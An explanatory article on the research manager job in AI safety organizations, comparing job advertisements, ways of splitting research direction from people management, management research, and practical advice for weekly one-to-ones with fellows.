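# The research manager role in AI safety organizations

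## What research managers are and which organizations employ them

In AI safety, the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, a research manager is responsible for researchers' progress, support and working conditions. Someone else usually makes the scientific decisions. AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and the fellowship programs that train newcomers all employ research managers, and the job can be quite different from one organization to another.

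Pivotal Research, a London organization that supports people working on global catastrophic risks, advertised a nine-week research training fellowship for 2026 with a cohort of about 25. Each fellow works on one project and meets one-to-one each week with a mentor, an outside researcher who supervises the science and may work at a place like Google DeepMind. One of Pivotal's research managers also supports the fellow each week, helping with project scoping, career planning and obstacles such as missing computing power or a conflict with a colleague. For example, a fellow would discuss a strange experimental result with the mentor, but would go to the research manager for help if three experiments were half finished with four weeks left.

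### Three kinds of work

It helps to split the management of research into three kinds of work, because employers bundle them differently.

*Research direction* means deciding which questions to work on, which methods to use and what the results mean. *People management* covers one-to-one meetings, feedback, performance evaluation, career development, wellbeing and hiring. *Project management* means turning a research aim into tasks, goals and dates, and following up on them.

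Managing a project overlaps with directing its research. For example, a manager who talks a fellow out of an experiment that cannot finish in time has done project management but has also changed the research. Still, most employers name one person who has the final say on the science, and that person is rarely the research manager. Job advertisements are a decent guide to who does what, though they describe the role the employer planned, which can change once someone holds it.

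### The manager beside a research lead

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself as an AI safety and research company. Its interpretability team tries to work out how language models function internally by reverse-engineering trained networks. *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an early Anthropic advertisement for the job, paired the manager with a "Technical Research Lead", the senior researcher who sets a team's scientific direction. The manager would handle careers and performance, run recruiting, look after relationships within and between teams, and improve processes such as research and code reviews. Anthropic did not make the manager primarily responsible for research direction because it thought leading a larger team in every respect was too much for one person. It called this split a default and said other splits had worked.

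The company later changed the title. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, which it published when it had no such post open, the manager's partner is an "individual contributor" research lead, someone who does research and does not manage people. The duties look much the same, except that the manager now partners with the lead "on direction" as well as on planning, hiring and people development, and must keep a deep understanding of the team's technical work. This could mean that the manager's share in the science has grown, or only that a recruiter reworded the advertisement, and the change in wording is weak evidence for either.

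What sets this version apart is that the researchers are permanent staff. The manager evaluates their performance, and the relationship has no end date.

### The research manager in a fellowship program

Most of the variety in the research manager job comes from fellowships, which have an obvious reason to employ research managers because mentors are busy. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, places emerging researchers with senior mentors, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, then called "scholars". The median scholar communicated with a mentor for about two hours a week, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, which describes mentor time as the program's limiting constraint.

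In MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for posts starting in January 2027, the program asks managers to talk to both fellows and mentors, to make sure there is a robust plan from where a project stands to where it needs to be, and to give feedback on papers. Some managers join the research team in a supporting role, and some have become co-authors. MATS also invites managers to lean on what they already know, under four headings:

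- theory, which includes informed feedback on research direction;
- engineering, which means helping fellows become better research engineers and building internal tools;
- management, which means structure and accountability for fellows and help with people management for mentors;
- communication, which means helping fellows present their work to influential audiences.

A MATS manager with a research background may be fairly involved in research direction, while another manager there may be barely involved. A few people start as senior research managers, who support researchers and also lead one to four other research managers.

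The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a Massachusetts nonprofit that does its own research and runs fellowships, is much stricter on this point. In its job posting, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, it tells applicants that they will not set research directions or objectives, because mentors and fellows are responsible for those. Research management is 70% of the job. The other 30% is running the program, which consists of reading groups, speaker events and weekly briefs on developments in the field. But research management here includes coaching fellows on debugging, data analysis and experimental methods, and choosing methods is part of research direction by the definition above. The rule therefore seems to mean that mentors and fellows make the final decisions, though the manager can still argue for a particular choice.

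The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and runs two three-month fellowships a year in London for 40 to 50 people each. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, the manager takes 10 to 15 fellows per cohort and meets each of them weekly. The manager has "primary ownership" of whether fellows set clear goals and timelines, while the fellows' supervisors, who act as mentors, have primary responsibility for feedback on the work itself. Fellows spend their first two weeks choosing a project, with input from the manager, the supervisor and the wider GovAI community.

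Unlike the Cambridge Boston initiative, ERA gives its research managers a lot of influence over the research. ERA is a nonprofit project that runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, and it plans a ten-week round for January 2027 on technical AI safety, AI governance and the overlap between them. In *AI Research Managers* (2025), ERA sought people to "direct, shape, and oversee" up to 15 projects each, help fellows find a project, and possibly act as mentors themselves. ERA also offered a part-time version in 2026, in which each manager would oversee five to eight projects from scoping to final output (*AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*). Managers also play a key role in finding each fellow's mentor, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so they influence the research before the fellow arrives.

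The research manager title continues to spread. Principles of Intelligence's *Research Manager* advertises a job on the PIBBSS Fellowship, a roughly three-month program in Cape Town with about 24 fellows in the winter of 2026–27. The organization wants someone to help fellows get past obstacles, maintain high research standards, and make sure the cohort's stay runs smoothly from opening retreat to final symposium. The last of these duties is closer to event management.

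Anthropic lists evaluating staff performance among the manager's duties, but none of these programs lists doing so for fellows. Several do involve managers in choosing fellows. GovAI's managers, for example, grade applications and conduct interviews. Someone other than the research manager sometimes shares responsibility for fellows' wellbeing. According to Rocket and colleagues, a Community Manager at MATS in winter 2023-24 dealt with conflicts and emotional support, and the program tried to keep that help separate from evaluation so that scholars would not be afraid to ask for it.

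### The manager in a nonprofit or government institute

Nonprofits with permanent researchers hire managers for them too, and GovAI uses the same title for both jobs. GovAI's *Research Manager* describes a post supporting the organization's own staff, when it had about 15 full-time researchers and expected to pass 25 within a year or two. This manager would run onboarding, hold one-to-ones with Research Scholars on one-year appointments, help set and track goals, and organize seminars and retreats. GovAI offered strategic input on research direction only to candidates with strong research backgrounds. Both GovAI posts include one-to-ones, but much of the other work differs.

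The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on existential risk from smarter-than-human AI. It focused on technical alignment research for most of its history and has turned to communication and governance since the summer of 2023. Its technical governance team studies the technical side of regulation and policy. MIRI's *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* role, from 2025, is more loosely defined than any of the others, and MIRI said it would consider people who wanted only part of it. The duties include managing relationships with policymakers and AI company employees, reviewing the team's work before publication, tracking projects towards deadlines, and running hiring rounds and fellowships. MIRI lists research contributions as a "bonus". It is the only one of these employers to list outside relationships first, which fits a team that writes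 for governments.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests ways to reduce them. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, it is the largest government team in the world on AI safety and security research. AISI's *Research Manager* (2025) advertises a job on its alignment team, which looks for ways to prevent AI models from trying to cause harm on their own initiative. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's Chief Scientist, leads the research, while the manager is responsible for the researchers, who include complexity theorists, game theorists and machine learning scientists. The manager gives them feedback and coaching and recruits more of them, often by approaching particular experts.

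Project management hardly appears in that advertisement, and elsewhere in the institute other staff do it. In a 2026 advertisement for its Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, AISI gives the work of unblocking issues and managing risk to "delivery" staff. In August 2026 it was also hiring a Technical Programme Manager to run research programs on cyber and autonomous systems. Those are different teams, so the alignment manager may not have had a delivery colleague. But AISI clearly treats delivery as a separate job, while Anthropic includes it in the manager's job.

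| Employer | Research direction | People management | Project management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, interpretability team | Shared with a research lead | Careers, performance, hiring | Yes |
| MATS, fellowship | Feedback, more from managers with research expertise | Coaching, career planning | Yes |
| Pivotal Research, fellowship | Help with scoping | Career planning | Scoping and blockers |
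| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, fellowship | Mentors and fellows decide | Coaching, selection of fellows | Yes |
| ERA, fellowship | Shapes projects, may also mentor | Guidance, selection of fellows | Yes |
| GovAI, fellowship | Input on project choice and plans | Coaching, career search, selection of fellows | Owns goals and timelines |
| GovAI, staff researchers | Only with a strong research background | Onboarding, one-to-ones, support for hiring | Supports and tracks goals |
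| MIRI, technical governance team | Not listed; own research a bonus | Hiring rounds, fellowships | Yes |
| AISI, alignment team | Chief Scientist leads | Feedback, coaching, hiring | Not listed |

### Where the title came from

The fellowship version of the job is only a few years old, and programs came to call it "research manager" in different ways. ERA first called its 2023 role "Cause Area Lead". In effective altruism, a cause area is a problem someone might devote a career to, such as AI risk or biosecurity. The old title emphasized the subject area and may have attracted different applicants than an advertisement for a manager would.

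At MATS, the research manager role grew out of personal support for scholars. Before winter 2023-24, MATS offered an opt-in service called Scholar Support, which Rocket and colleagues describe as one-to-one sessions on research planning, career planning, productivity and communication. Support staff did not usually meet the mentors, and scholars who shared a mentor could see different staff members, so nobody was well placed to notice problems those scholars had in common.

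In autumn 2023, a MATS program coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, one of the mentors, piloted a new arrangement. The coordinator held a mandatory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars to ask about progress, main bottlenecks, computing resources used and needed, and any feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a weekly report to him. This meant one person followed the work of all of a mentor's scholars and also had a working relationship with the mentor. Perez was delighted, and MATS, which had already been planning to move in this direction, made Research Management its main offer for the winter cohort.

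The role changed along with its name. Scholar Support worked only for the scholar, whereas a research manager also reports to the mentor, whose wishes may differ from the scholar's.

### The other research managers

A search for "research manager" jobs will mostly turn up a different role. Universities have used the title for much longer than AI safety organizations have, for people who handle grants, contracts, compliance and administration. *RM Comp*, a European competence framework for this profession (O'Regan and Zsár, 2024), uses "Research Manager" as an umbrella term for people who "enable, facilitate and support the performance of research". Its examples include pre-award officers, who help researchers apply for funding, and post-award officers, who manage grants after they are awarded. It also includes financial managers, legal advisers, data stewards, research ethics advisers and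 technology transfer officers. SRAI, a professional society for research administrators, likewise gives pre-award, post-award and research compliance separate headings in its career framework.

Taken literally, the European definition covers AI safety's research managers. O'Regan and Zsár include companies and nongovernmental organizations among the employers, project managers among the jobs, and line management and talent development among the skills. The focus of the work differs, however. A grants officer mostly works between a university and its funders or regulators, and can do the job well without knowing whether a given doctoral student is stuck this week. A research manager at MATS or GovAI mostly has to know whether individual researchers are stuck.

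## Dividing research direction from people management

An organization that employs researchers has to decide who chooses the research and who looks after the people doing it. One person can do both, or a research lead can share the work with a research manager, as on Anthropic's interpretability team. In most fellowship programs, a mentor supervises the science, a research manager supports the fellow, and the fellow runs the project.

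Ben Kuhn's essay *Categories of leadership on technical teams* (2024), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, divides team leadership into four responsibilities: overall direction, technical leadership, people management, and project management. Overall direction means making sure the team has the right goal and an achievable plan for reaching it, and technical leadership means being responsible for the quality of the technical work. On a research team, these two together make up research direction. Kuhn thinks that looking for one person who is great at all four is often a "unicorn hunt", and that even someone who is good enough at everything usually excels at only one or two.

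### Three ways to share the work

Companies often end up with a single leader by default, because they make their strongest technical person a manager and expect that person to take on all four responsibilities. Kuhn calls this role a "tech lead manager". Some people do fine in it. More commonly, he writes, the new manager is weak at something, most often people management, and has too many other duties to get better at it.

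Combining the two roles in one person still has advantages. Researchers have one person to ask, their reviewer understands their work, and nobody has to negotiate between priorities and staffing. Some employers look for something close to this, though with the overall direction left to a Director. A *Research Manager* advertisement on the PCDN job board, from a group that has recently worked on AI value systems, describes a senior researcher who solves hard technical problems, manages people and holds the team accountable, and translates the Director's strategy into the team's daily work.

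Anthropic's longest-running example of a pair is the interpretability team. In Kuhn's account, Chris Olah owned overall direction and technical leadership there, while Shan Carter owned people and project management. (Kuhn added that this had changed a bit once the team had several sub-teams.)

Anthropic divided only some of its teams this way. On its inference team, which builds the service that runs the company's models, managers set priorities, hire and coach, while several senior engineers each lead the technical work on one part of the system. Kuhn says the teams differ because choosing what to do next in interpretability took a lot of technical intuition. The interpretability team bet heavily on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and the bet led to several major results. A manager from outside the field would have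 had little basis for making that bet. Many engineering teams can set their priorities with less of this kind of judgement.

Whether an employer should let a team's manager set its research priorities depends largely on how much technical judgement it takes to pick the next project. The manager could probably do so on a team that mostly answers requests from governments, but probably shouldn't on a team working on speculative theory.

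Anthropic has a similar arrangement at the top. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one direct report, and every other senior leader reports to the president, his sister Daniela Amodei. He called this "incredibly freeing", but he is the one who gave up the meetings, so his view is weak evidence of how well it works for everyone else.

At MATS, the mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*. The research manager provides one-to-one support alongside these meetings, and this support can also cover the research. *About my Job*, a MATS research manager's account of the work, describes "pseudo-mentorship", which includes feedback on experiments and advice on whether a research direction is tractable and serves the goals of AI safety. The fellow and mentor are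 free to ignore this input.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten its interpretability manager advertisement several times, and the versions differ on how firmly they separate the manager from the science. The early version, live by April 2024, argued that leading a larger team in engineering, research, project management and people management is too much for one person. The same text also appeared as Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, which sought two managers for two of the team's three subteams. Each of these subteams would therefore pair a lead with a manager, both close to the daily work.

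By October 2024, Anthropic had adopted the strictest version of the split. It told applicants that their primary responsibilities would be "people, project and performance management" and pointed anyone more interested in direct technical contributions to its Research Scientist post. It kept the explanation about one person having too much to do but dropped its remark that other splits had worked.

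The division was already less strict in an advertisement for another safety team a few months later. Anthropic's *Team Manager, Alignment RL* (2025) was for a team that develops ways to improve models' values, honesty and character. The manager would work with the research lead both to develop the team's roadmap and to carry it out, and Anthropic was looking for someone with at least five years of technical experience.

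The interpretability advertisement also changed. Anthropic was using the wording about partnering with the research lead "on direction" by June 2025. The full text live in January 2026 no longer included the statement that the manager was not primarily responsible for direction, or the explanation about one person having too much to do. In September 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed the post as an expression of interest, with the manager partnering on direction.

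The technical requirements also went up. In 2024 Anthropic listed a year of technical experience as something strong candidates might have, but by January 2026 it listed a background in machine learning or a related field among the main qualifications. This makes it somewhat more likely that the manager's share in the science actually grew. The growth in sub-teams may be one reason, since a single research lead can't follow every project in several of them, but Anthropic's advertisements don't explain the change.

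The 2024 versions made it fairly clear who would win a disagreement about direction. Whatever the reason for the change, the newer wording, "partner on direction", does not, so applicants have good reason to ask.

### Who decides what on a team of eight

Suppose eight researchers are studying whether language models conceal their reasoning. Under the first arrangement, one leader runs the team. Under the second, a research lead and a research manager share that job. Under the third, the eight are fellows, four mentors each supervise two of them, and one research manager supports all eight.

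The table below illustrates one way to divide the responsibilities. It follows the advertisements and Kuhn's account where they make clear who does what, and the rest is a judgement about what would work. A real team may well divide some responsibilities differently.

| Decision | One leader | Research lead and research manager | Mentor, research manager and fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next project | Leader decides, researchers advise | Research lead decides, manager must agree that the team can staff it | Fellow decides, mentor must agree, manager advises on scope |
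| Method for an experiment | Researcher decides, leader advises | Researcher decides, research lead advises | Fellow decides, mentor advises |
| Who works on which project | Leader decides, researchers advise | Manager decides, research lead must agree | Program matches fellows with mentors, who must agree |
| Shares of computing power | Leader decides, researchers advise | Research lead decides, manager advises and asks the company for more | Program decides, mentor and manager advise |
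| Date for a paper draft | Leader decides, authors advise | Manager decides, research lead must agree | Fellow decides, mentor must agree, manager follows up |
| Order of authors | Leader decides, authors must agree | Research lead decides, authors must agree, manager mediates | Mentor decides, fellow must agree, manager mediates |
| Whether a result is ready to publish | Leader decides, authors advise | Research lead decides, manager advises on timing | Fellow decides, mentor must agree, manager gives feedback |
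| Hiring a ninth researcher | Leader decides, team advises | Manager decides, research lead must agree | Program decides, mentor must agree, manager advises |
| A poor performance review | Leader decides | Manager decides, research lead must agree | No formal review; manager raises the problem with fellow and mentor |
| Promotion, or a fellow's extension | Leader decides | Manager decides, research lead advises | Program decides, mentor and manager advise |
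| Lighter workload after an illness | Leader decides | Manager decides, research lead adjusts the plan | Fellow decides, manager advises, mentor adjusts the plan |
| Ending a project | Leader decides, researchers advise | Research lead decides, manager advises | Fellow decides, mentor and manager advise |

The single leader makes eleven of the twelve decisions. This is quick, but it leaves a researcher with no one else to turn to when the leader is part of the problem. Authorship disputes are the obvious case, because the leader is often an author and would be ruling on their own credit. A separate manager usually has no stake in the author order and can mediate. MATS managers who become co-authors lose that advantage on those papers.

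The manager makes six of the decisions and the research lead makes five. Five of those eleven also need the other person's agreement, and the pair could get stuck on these. For example, the research lead may want to start a new project at once while the manager knows that the only two people who could do it are already late on something else. If the manager and research lead get on badly, nearly every important change to the team's work will go to their boss.

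The research manager in the triangle decides none of the twelve. Some programs, such as ERA's, give the manager more say, but a fellowship manager mostly has to rely on persuasion. For example, the manager may be the first to see that a project can't be finished before the program ends, and can ask the fellow to plan the remaining weeks and show the plan to the mentor, but the project continues if the fellow and mentor still want it to.

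### Whether the job differs from a senior researcher's

Managing a team of about eight people is a separate job from being its senior researcher, though with a team of three it probably isn't.

The difference is largely one of workload. In *An Elegant Puzzle*, a book on managing software engineers, Will Larson recommends that a manager support six to eight engineers. He writes that managers with fewer than four tend to act as tech lead managers and do some of the design and implementation themselves. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, but simple arithmetic supports them. If a manager spends an hour a week with each researcher and half an hour preparing, three researchers take four and a half hours and eight take twelve, before hiring, reviews and planning. A manager with three researchers can still run experiments, but one with eight will struggle to. This is consistent with Anthropic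 giving its "too much for one person" reason only for larger teams.

Kuhn says that technical leaders are fairly often individual contributors, because doing the work themselves gives them detailed context and quick feedback. A research lead who stops doing research may therefore get worse at choosing research directions. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* points out that research also needs long uninterrupted stretches, so too many meetings in a week harm the work. Handing the one-to-ones to someone else protects the time the lead needs to set direction.

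The saving is smaller than twelve hours, though. Researchers still need technical mentoring, which Kuhn says often comes from whoever is responsible for technical direction. If the lead also meets everyone regularly, the organization has added a manager's salary and more meetings for the researchers. Having a separate manager does reliably relieve the lead of recruiting, career planning, reviews and following up on deadlines.

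A research manager's motive for doing the job can differ from a researcher's. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, the most important thing for research managers in fellowships is to want to help people, and wanting to do research isn't necessary.

The best evidence that research ability and management ability differ comes from other occupations. In *What Do Managers Do?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper circulated without peer review, Benson and Shaw (2025) survey economic research on managers and conclude that performance in a non-managerial job remains a poor predictor of performance as a manager. One study they draw on, Benson and colleagues (2019), examined sales workers in 131 firms. The firms gave a lot of weight to people's own sales when choosing managers, although collaboration with other salespeople better predicted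 success as a manager. Weidmann and colleagues (2024) found that managers selected for economic decision-making and fluid intelligence did better than those selected for their skill at the task.

People skills also seem to matter in technical companies. Hoffman and Tadelis (2021) used surveys to measure managers' people skills at a large high-tech firm. They found that replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th corresponded to 60% lower staff turnover. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the staff did better work.

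None of these studies covers research teams. Managing researchers also involves judging half-finished experiments much more than managing salespeople involves making sales calls, so past performance could well predict management ability better in research. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that the best scientist will be the best manager.

Benson and Shaw's own distinction is between people managers and project managers. When people work independently, and either measurable results or enthusiasm for the work keeps them going, their managers mostly hire, train and retain them. When people depend on each other to produce something together, their managers mostly plan, allocate and monitor. The paper illustrates this with a large North American bank. Managers in wealth management oversaw an average of 11.89 people, who had a lot of autonomy once trained. Managers in risk management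 oversaw an average of 4.39 and worked alongside them. Benson and Shaw also examined the skills listed by about 38 million managers on LinkedIn, where people management and project management formed separate clusters. (These are the skills that people advertise, which may differ from what they do all day.)

Fellowships look like the first type of work. Each fellow has their own project, and each GovAI manager takes 10 to 15 fellows, close to the wealth managers' twelve. An interpretability team that shares code and experiments looks more like the second type. But Benson and Shaw divide the roles differently from Anthropic, where the same manager handles both people and projects, and the science is led separately. They also don't test whether two leaders do better than one. If anything, the bank's risk division favors a single leader, because its managers learned to evaluate their group's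 work partly by taking part in it.

### Two bosses and blurred accountability

If the team of eight goes a year without a useful result, the research lead can blame slow execution and the manager can blame the choice of projects, whereas a single leader would be responsible for both.

Giving every decision a single owner, as the table does, makes clear who should have ended a failing project, but not who is responsible for a bad year as a whole, which usually has several causes. Someone above the pair has to be willing to work that out. In a small nonprofit that person is the director, who may have hired a manager to reduce this kind of work.

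Evidence on engineering teams suggests that having two bosses can work well, but that their relative influence matters. *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (Katz and Allen, 1981) examined teams whose engineers formally reported to two managers. The project manager had to deliver on schedule and within budget. The functional manager ran a technical department and was more concerned with the quality of the work. Katz and Allen sampled projects from two government laboratories, three nonprofits and five companies, and kept the 104 in which at least a quarter of the members actually had two bosses.

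Team members used a seven-point scale to say which manager had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, who joined the project, and the wider organization. Katz and Allen averaged the answers for each project and counted scores between 3.5 and 4.5 as balanced. Separately, managers at least one level above both bosses rated each project's performance on a five-point scale. On average, four or five managers rated each project, and they largely agreed.

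Within the project, balanced influence was associated with better performance, most clearly when Katz and Allen combined the questions about work details, pay and staffing. When they analyzed the questions separately, the result for work details fell just short of significance, and influence over staffing made no difference.

The result for influence in the wider organization was the opposite, which surprised Katz and Allen. Projects performed best when the project manager had more of this influence than the functional manager, and worst when the two were equal. Success might have made the project managers influential, so Katz and Allen separately examined projects whose manager had been in place for less than two years and so had little time to build a reputation from the work. The same pattern appeared, with these projects averaging 3.56 under a dominant project manager, 3.22 under a dominant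 functional manager and 3.07 when the two were equal.

Katz and Allen's 1985 article used a smaller sample, 86 teams in nine organizations, and its main result was different. Balanced influence over pay still went with better performance, but teams did best when the project manager had more influence in the organization and the functional manager had more influence over the technical details. This result fits a pair like Olah and Carter better than the 1981 result does, because each manager has a clear area of their own.

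The evidence is all correlational, and the senior managers who rated the projects may have favored the project managers they heard from most. The roles also don't match those in AI safety organizations exactly. A research lead protects the quality of the work, as a functional manager does. A research manager follows up on deadlines, as a project manager does, but also handles pay and promotion, which functional managers dominated in almost 80% of the 1981 projects.

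For an AI safety organization, the most useful result is probably the one about the wider organization, which suggests that two leaders work better when one is clearly senior than when they have equal standing. An organization that hires a manager alongside a research lead should decide which of them represents the team in decisions about budgets and computing power, and then tell the team.

### A manager who cannot judge the work

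A manager who can't follow the research has to rely on other people's judgment of who is doing well. The manager may then reward people who explain themselves confidently, or overlook a researcher who has no results but chose a hard problem and handled it well.

Kuhn suggests a minimum: the manager should be able to follow most discussions without slowing them down and tell who is right in most debates without relying on trust, but needn't have the most technical depth on the team. He also describes an arrangement that worked without meeting this minimum. At Wave, a company where he previously worked, the people managing product teams often came from non-technical backgrounds. Each manager worked with a tech lead, who had a formal role and also reported to an engineering manager. The manager and tech lead both held one-to-ones with every team member, and they wrote performance reviews together.

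This answers the objection, but it also means the tech lead did a good deal of people management. Performance evaluation seems to be the part of the job an organization can't hand entirely to the manager, so in the table a poor review needs the research lead's agreement. The pay result in both versions of Katz and Allen's study supports this, at least weakly. In the 1981 version the result held for companies and nonprofits but not for government projects, which did better when the project manager controlled pay and promotion. Only two government laboratories took part, so the exception isn't a strong reason for a government institute to do things differently.

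A single expert leader may also give a poor review to someone whose work was careful and well argued because they disagree about which research matters. A manager without a position in that dispute is more likely to notice that the work was good, provided that the manager understands it well enough to tell a scientific disagreement from poor performance.

### Researchers who go around the manager

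Researchers could also treat the manager as a formality and take everything to the research lead, whose opinion of their work they care about more. Katz and Allen call this kind of problem a "paper matrix", in which the organization chart shows two bosses but staff pay attention to only one. They argue that appearances alone can cause it. If both managers helped set an engineer's raise but only the department head tells the engineer about it, the engineer will conclude that only the department head matters.

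In a pair like Anthropic's, either leader could lose influence over researchers. Because the manager runs performance and careers, researchers might put the manager's deadlines ahead of the lead's scientific judgement. Or they might care mostly about getting onto a good project, and go to the lead instead. In either case, both leaders should visibly take part in reviews, and each should redirect questions that belong to the other. If a researcher asks the lead for a later deadline and the lead simply agrees, the researcher learns that the manager's dates don't count. The lead could instead say that the request seems reasonable but the manager has to confirm it, which takes a little longer but preserves the manager's authority over deadlines.

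The research manager in a fellowship is in a weaker position because they control neither pay nor the choice of project. The mentor knows the fellow's field and may later write a reference, so a fellow loses little by listening to the mentor and ignoring the research manager. Mandatory weekly check-ins, like those MATS introduced in its 2023 pilot, at least ensure that the fellow and research manager talk.

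But research managers' lack of power over fellows is also useful. A fellow can tell a research manager that a project is failing, or that the mentor keeps canceling meetings, without worrying that the same person will write a performance review. Permanent staff have more reason to be guarded with a manager who handles their pay. So when a fellowship gives its research managers a say in who gets an extension, fellows may take them more seriously but be less open with them about problems.

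## The weekly work with each researcher

Most of a research manager's contact with a researcher is in one-to-ones, which are regular private meetings. In fellowship programs, the manager and fellow usually meet weekly to agree on goals for the coming week, and between meetings the manager reads drafts and deals with problems. Nearly all the detailed accounts of this cycle come from fellowships, where a manager typically has two or three months with each person and so can't take a month to work out how to be useful.

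### Agreeing how to work together

Academic research groups have some good models for the first meeting. *Mentorship and Development*, part of the Kiang Lab's manual, describes a conversation in a newcomer's first weeks about the working relationship, separate from any discussion of the research. The mentor and newcomer agree on how often and how long to meet (for example, thirty minutes a week or an hour every two weeks) and how they prefer to communicate. They write down what they decide and revisit it later.

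Northwestern University has a template for a written mentoring agreement, with blanks for the project's goals, both people's personal or professional goals, their "shared vision of success", and the mentee's hours. Signing a form like this would be excessive in a nine-week fellowship, but the part about success is worth borrowing. In ERA's 2023 fellowship, one fellow realized that they and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project. This caused no major problems, but the two could have discovered the difference in the first week.

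ERA also encourages "work-with-me" documents, in which people describe how they like to work. *Working with me*, a machine learning supervisor's page for students, is one example. The supervisor explains that students are responsible for their project, including planning it, running experiments and debugging code, and asks them to say early on what they want to get out of it. A research manager's version could be half a page and should probably state what the manager can't help with.

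In the first meeting, a research manager could reasonably ask:

- What do you want to have by the end? (It might be a paper, a job, or a decision about whether research suits you.)
- How often do you see your mentor, and what do you already get from those meetings?
- Do you want me to ask about the project between meetings?
- Do you prefer criticism in conversation or in writing?
- What may I pass on to your mentor?

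Some fellows at ERA explicitly wanted their managers to ask about their projects during coffee breaks. The managers assumed that others would find this stressful, so by default they asked only when it came naturally.

Some of this work can start before the program does. ERA's managers spent one to three hours meeting with each fellow, and another hour or two reading, to clarify the project's theory of change (how the research is supposed to reduce risk). They had more to do beforehand than most research managers because ERA accepted fellows who didn't yet have a mentor.

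### What the manager can offer

Cameron Holmes was a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, mostly during the extension phase, when fellows continue their projects after the main program. In *About my Job*, he lists the services he aspired to offer:

- project management and accountability, including research plans, weekly goals, and daily meetings or written updates;
- coaching, including checks on wellbeing, longer-term goals, and "productivity debugging";
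- feedback on the research direction and on which experiments to run;
- comments on draft papers and blog posts;
- career help, including job and funding applications and mock interviews;
- introductions to possible collaborators;
- help with the program's own systems, such as computing power and reimbursements.

Holmes doesn't claim to have provided all of this to everyone. With some fellows, the relationship amounted to a short weekly check on progress.

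Managers have different strengths, which MATS staff discuss by imagining a role-playing game character with 15 skill points to spend across the main parts of the job. Holmes gave himself six for people management, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching. Other managers divided their points very differently, which fits with MATS letting managers specialize. Holmes thinks part of being good at the job is knowing your own strengths and quickly spotting which of a fellow's needs they match.

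The exercise could also help a program match managers with fellows. A manager with one point for research supervision is a bad match for a fellow whose mentor is rarely available, but might be ideal for one who has an attentive mentor and doesn't know how to plan a week. Other managers can fill some of the gaps. ERA's fellows liked having several managers around the office to ask for advice.

Holmes describes his approach as "servant leadership" and "radical candor". Servant leadership means that leaders exist to serve the people they lead, so a manager starts from what a fellow needs to do good work. Radical candor, a phrase from a management book by Kim Scott, means telling people directly what you think is wrong with their work while showing that you care about them.

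A manager who mainly wants to serve may hesitate to criticize, and Holmes admits that pushing back took him a conscious effort. But he thinks being too deferential fails the fellow, because a manager who is very supportive and not critical enough early on can help steer them into weeks of uninformative experiments. Criticism that prevents this also serves the fellow, so he challenged fellows' plans, theories of change and conclusions.

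Criticism is easier to act on when it concerns something specific. *Best Practices*, the University of North Carolina's advice for faculty mentors, draws on radical candor for a four-part formula: the context, an observation about behavior, its result, and an invitation to help find a solution. For example, a research manager might say that in each of the last two one-to-ones (context), the fellow brought a new experiment while the first result remained unwritten (observation), so the mentor has had nothing to comment on (result). The manager could then ask what would make it easier to write up the first result this week (invitation). It's also sensible to raise only one or two important problems at a time, because a fellow who leaves with nine criticisms will probably fix the easiest ones.

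### The one-to-one

Holmes's one-to-ones lasted about 30 minutes and ERA's about an hour. At ERA, managers and fellows met at the same time each week, and most managers used a template that put the main business first, then anything else the fellow wanted to discuss. The manager led the meeting and took notes, then asked whether the fellow wanted to add anything to the notes. ERA advises against adding topics on the spot, because the fellow can't prepare for them.

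ERA's example agenda for the second week has five items. The manager first asks about pressing questions or concerns. The manager and fellow then discuss the midpoint presentation, and the manager stresses that its content matters more than polished slides. Next, they discuss how things are going and how the fellow's goals have changed since the start. The fourth item is open time for whatever the fellow finds useful, such as their research or general trends in the field. The meeting ends with remaining questions, next steps, and concrete deliverables for the following week.

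The table below adapts this into an agenda for any week. It adds a review of the previous week's goals, a search for flaws in planned experiments, and preparation for fellows' meetings with their mentors. Holmes did the last two in his meetings. The minutes given for each item are only a suggestion.

| Item | One hour | Half an hour | Questions for the fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check-in | 5 min | 3 min | How are you? Is anything urgent? |
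| Last week's goals | 10 min | 5 min | What took longer than you expected, and why? |
| Current work and blockers | 15 min | 9 min | What are you least sure about? What result would change your plan? |
| Next milestone or mentor meeting | 5 min | 3 min | What do you need your mentor to decide? |
| Open time | 15 min | 5 min | What would you like to talk about? |
| Next week's goals | 10 min | 5 min | What will exist by our next meeting that doesn't exist now? |

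The check-in comes first because a fellow who has slept badly for a week or has just lost a job offer will answer every later question differently, and the manager should know that before discussing deadlines. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* gives the same order, with the person before the project.

The open time is the easiest to cut, and the manager should protect it. Some ERA fellows said afterwards that they would have liked more unstructured time in these meetings, for quick feedback and reflection. If the manager writes the agenda alone, it will also tend to cover the manager's concerns. One remedy is to keep the agenda in a shared document and let the fellow add to it the day before, which gives both time to prepare.

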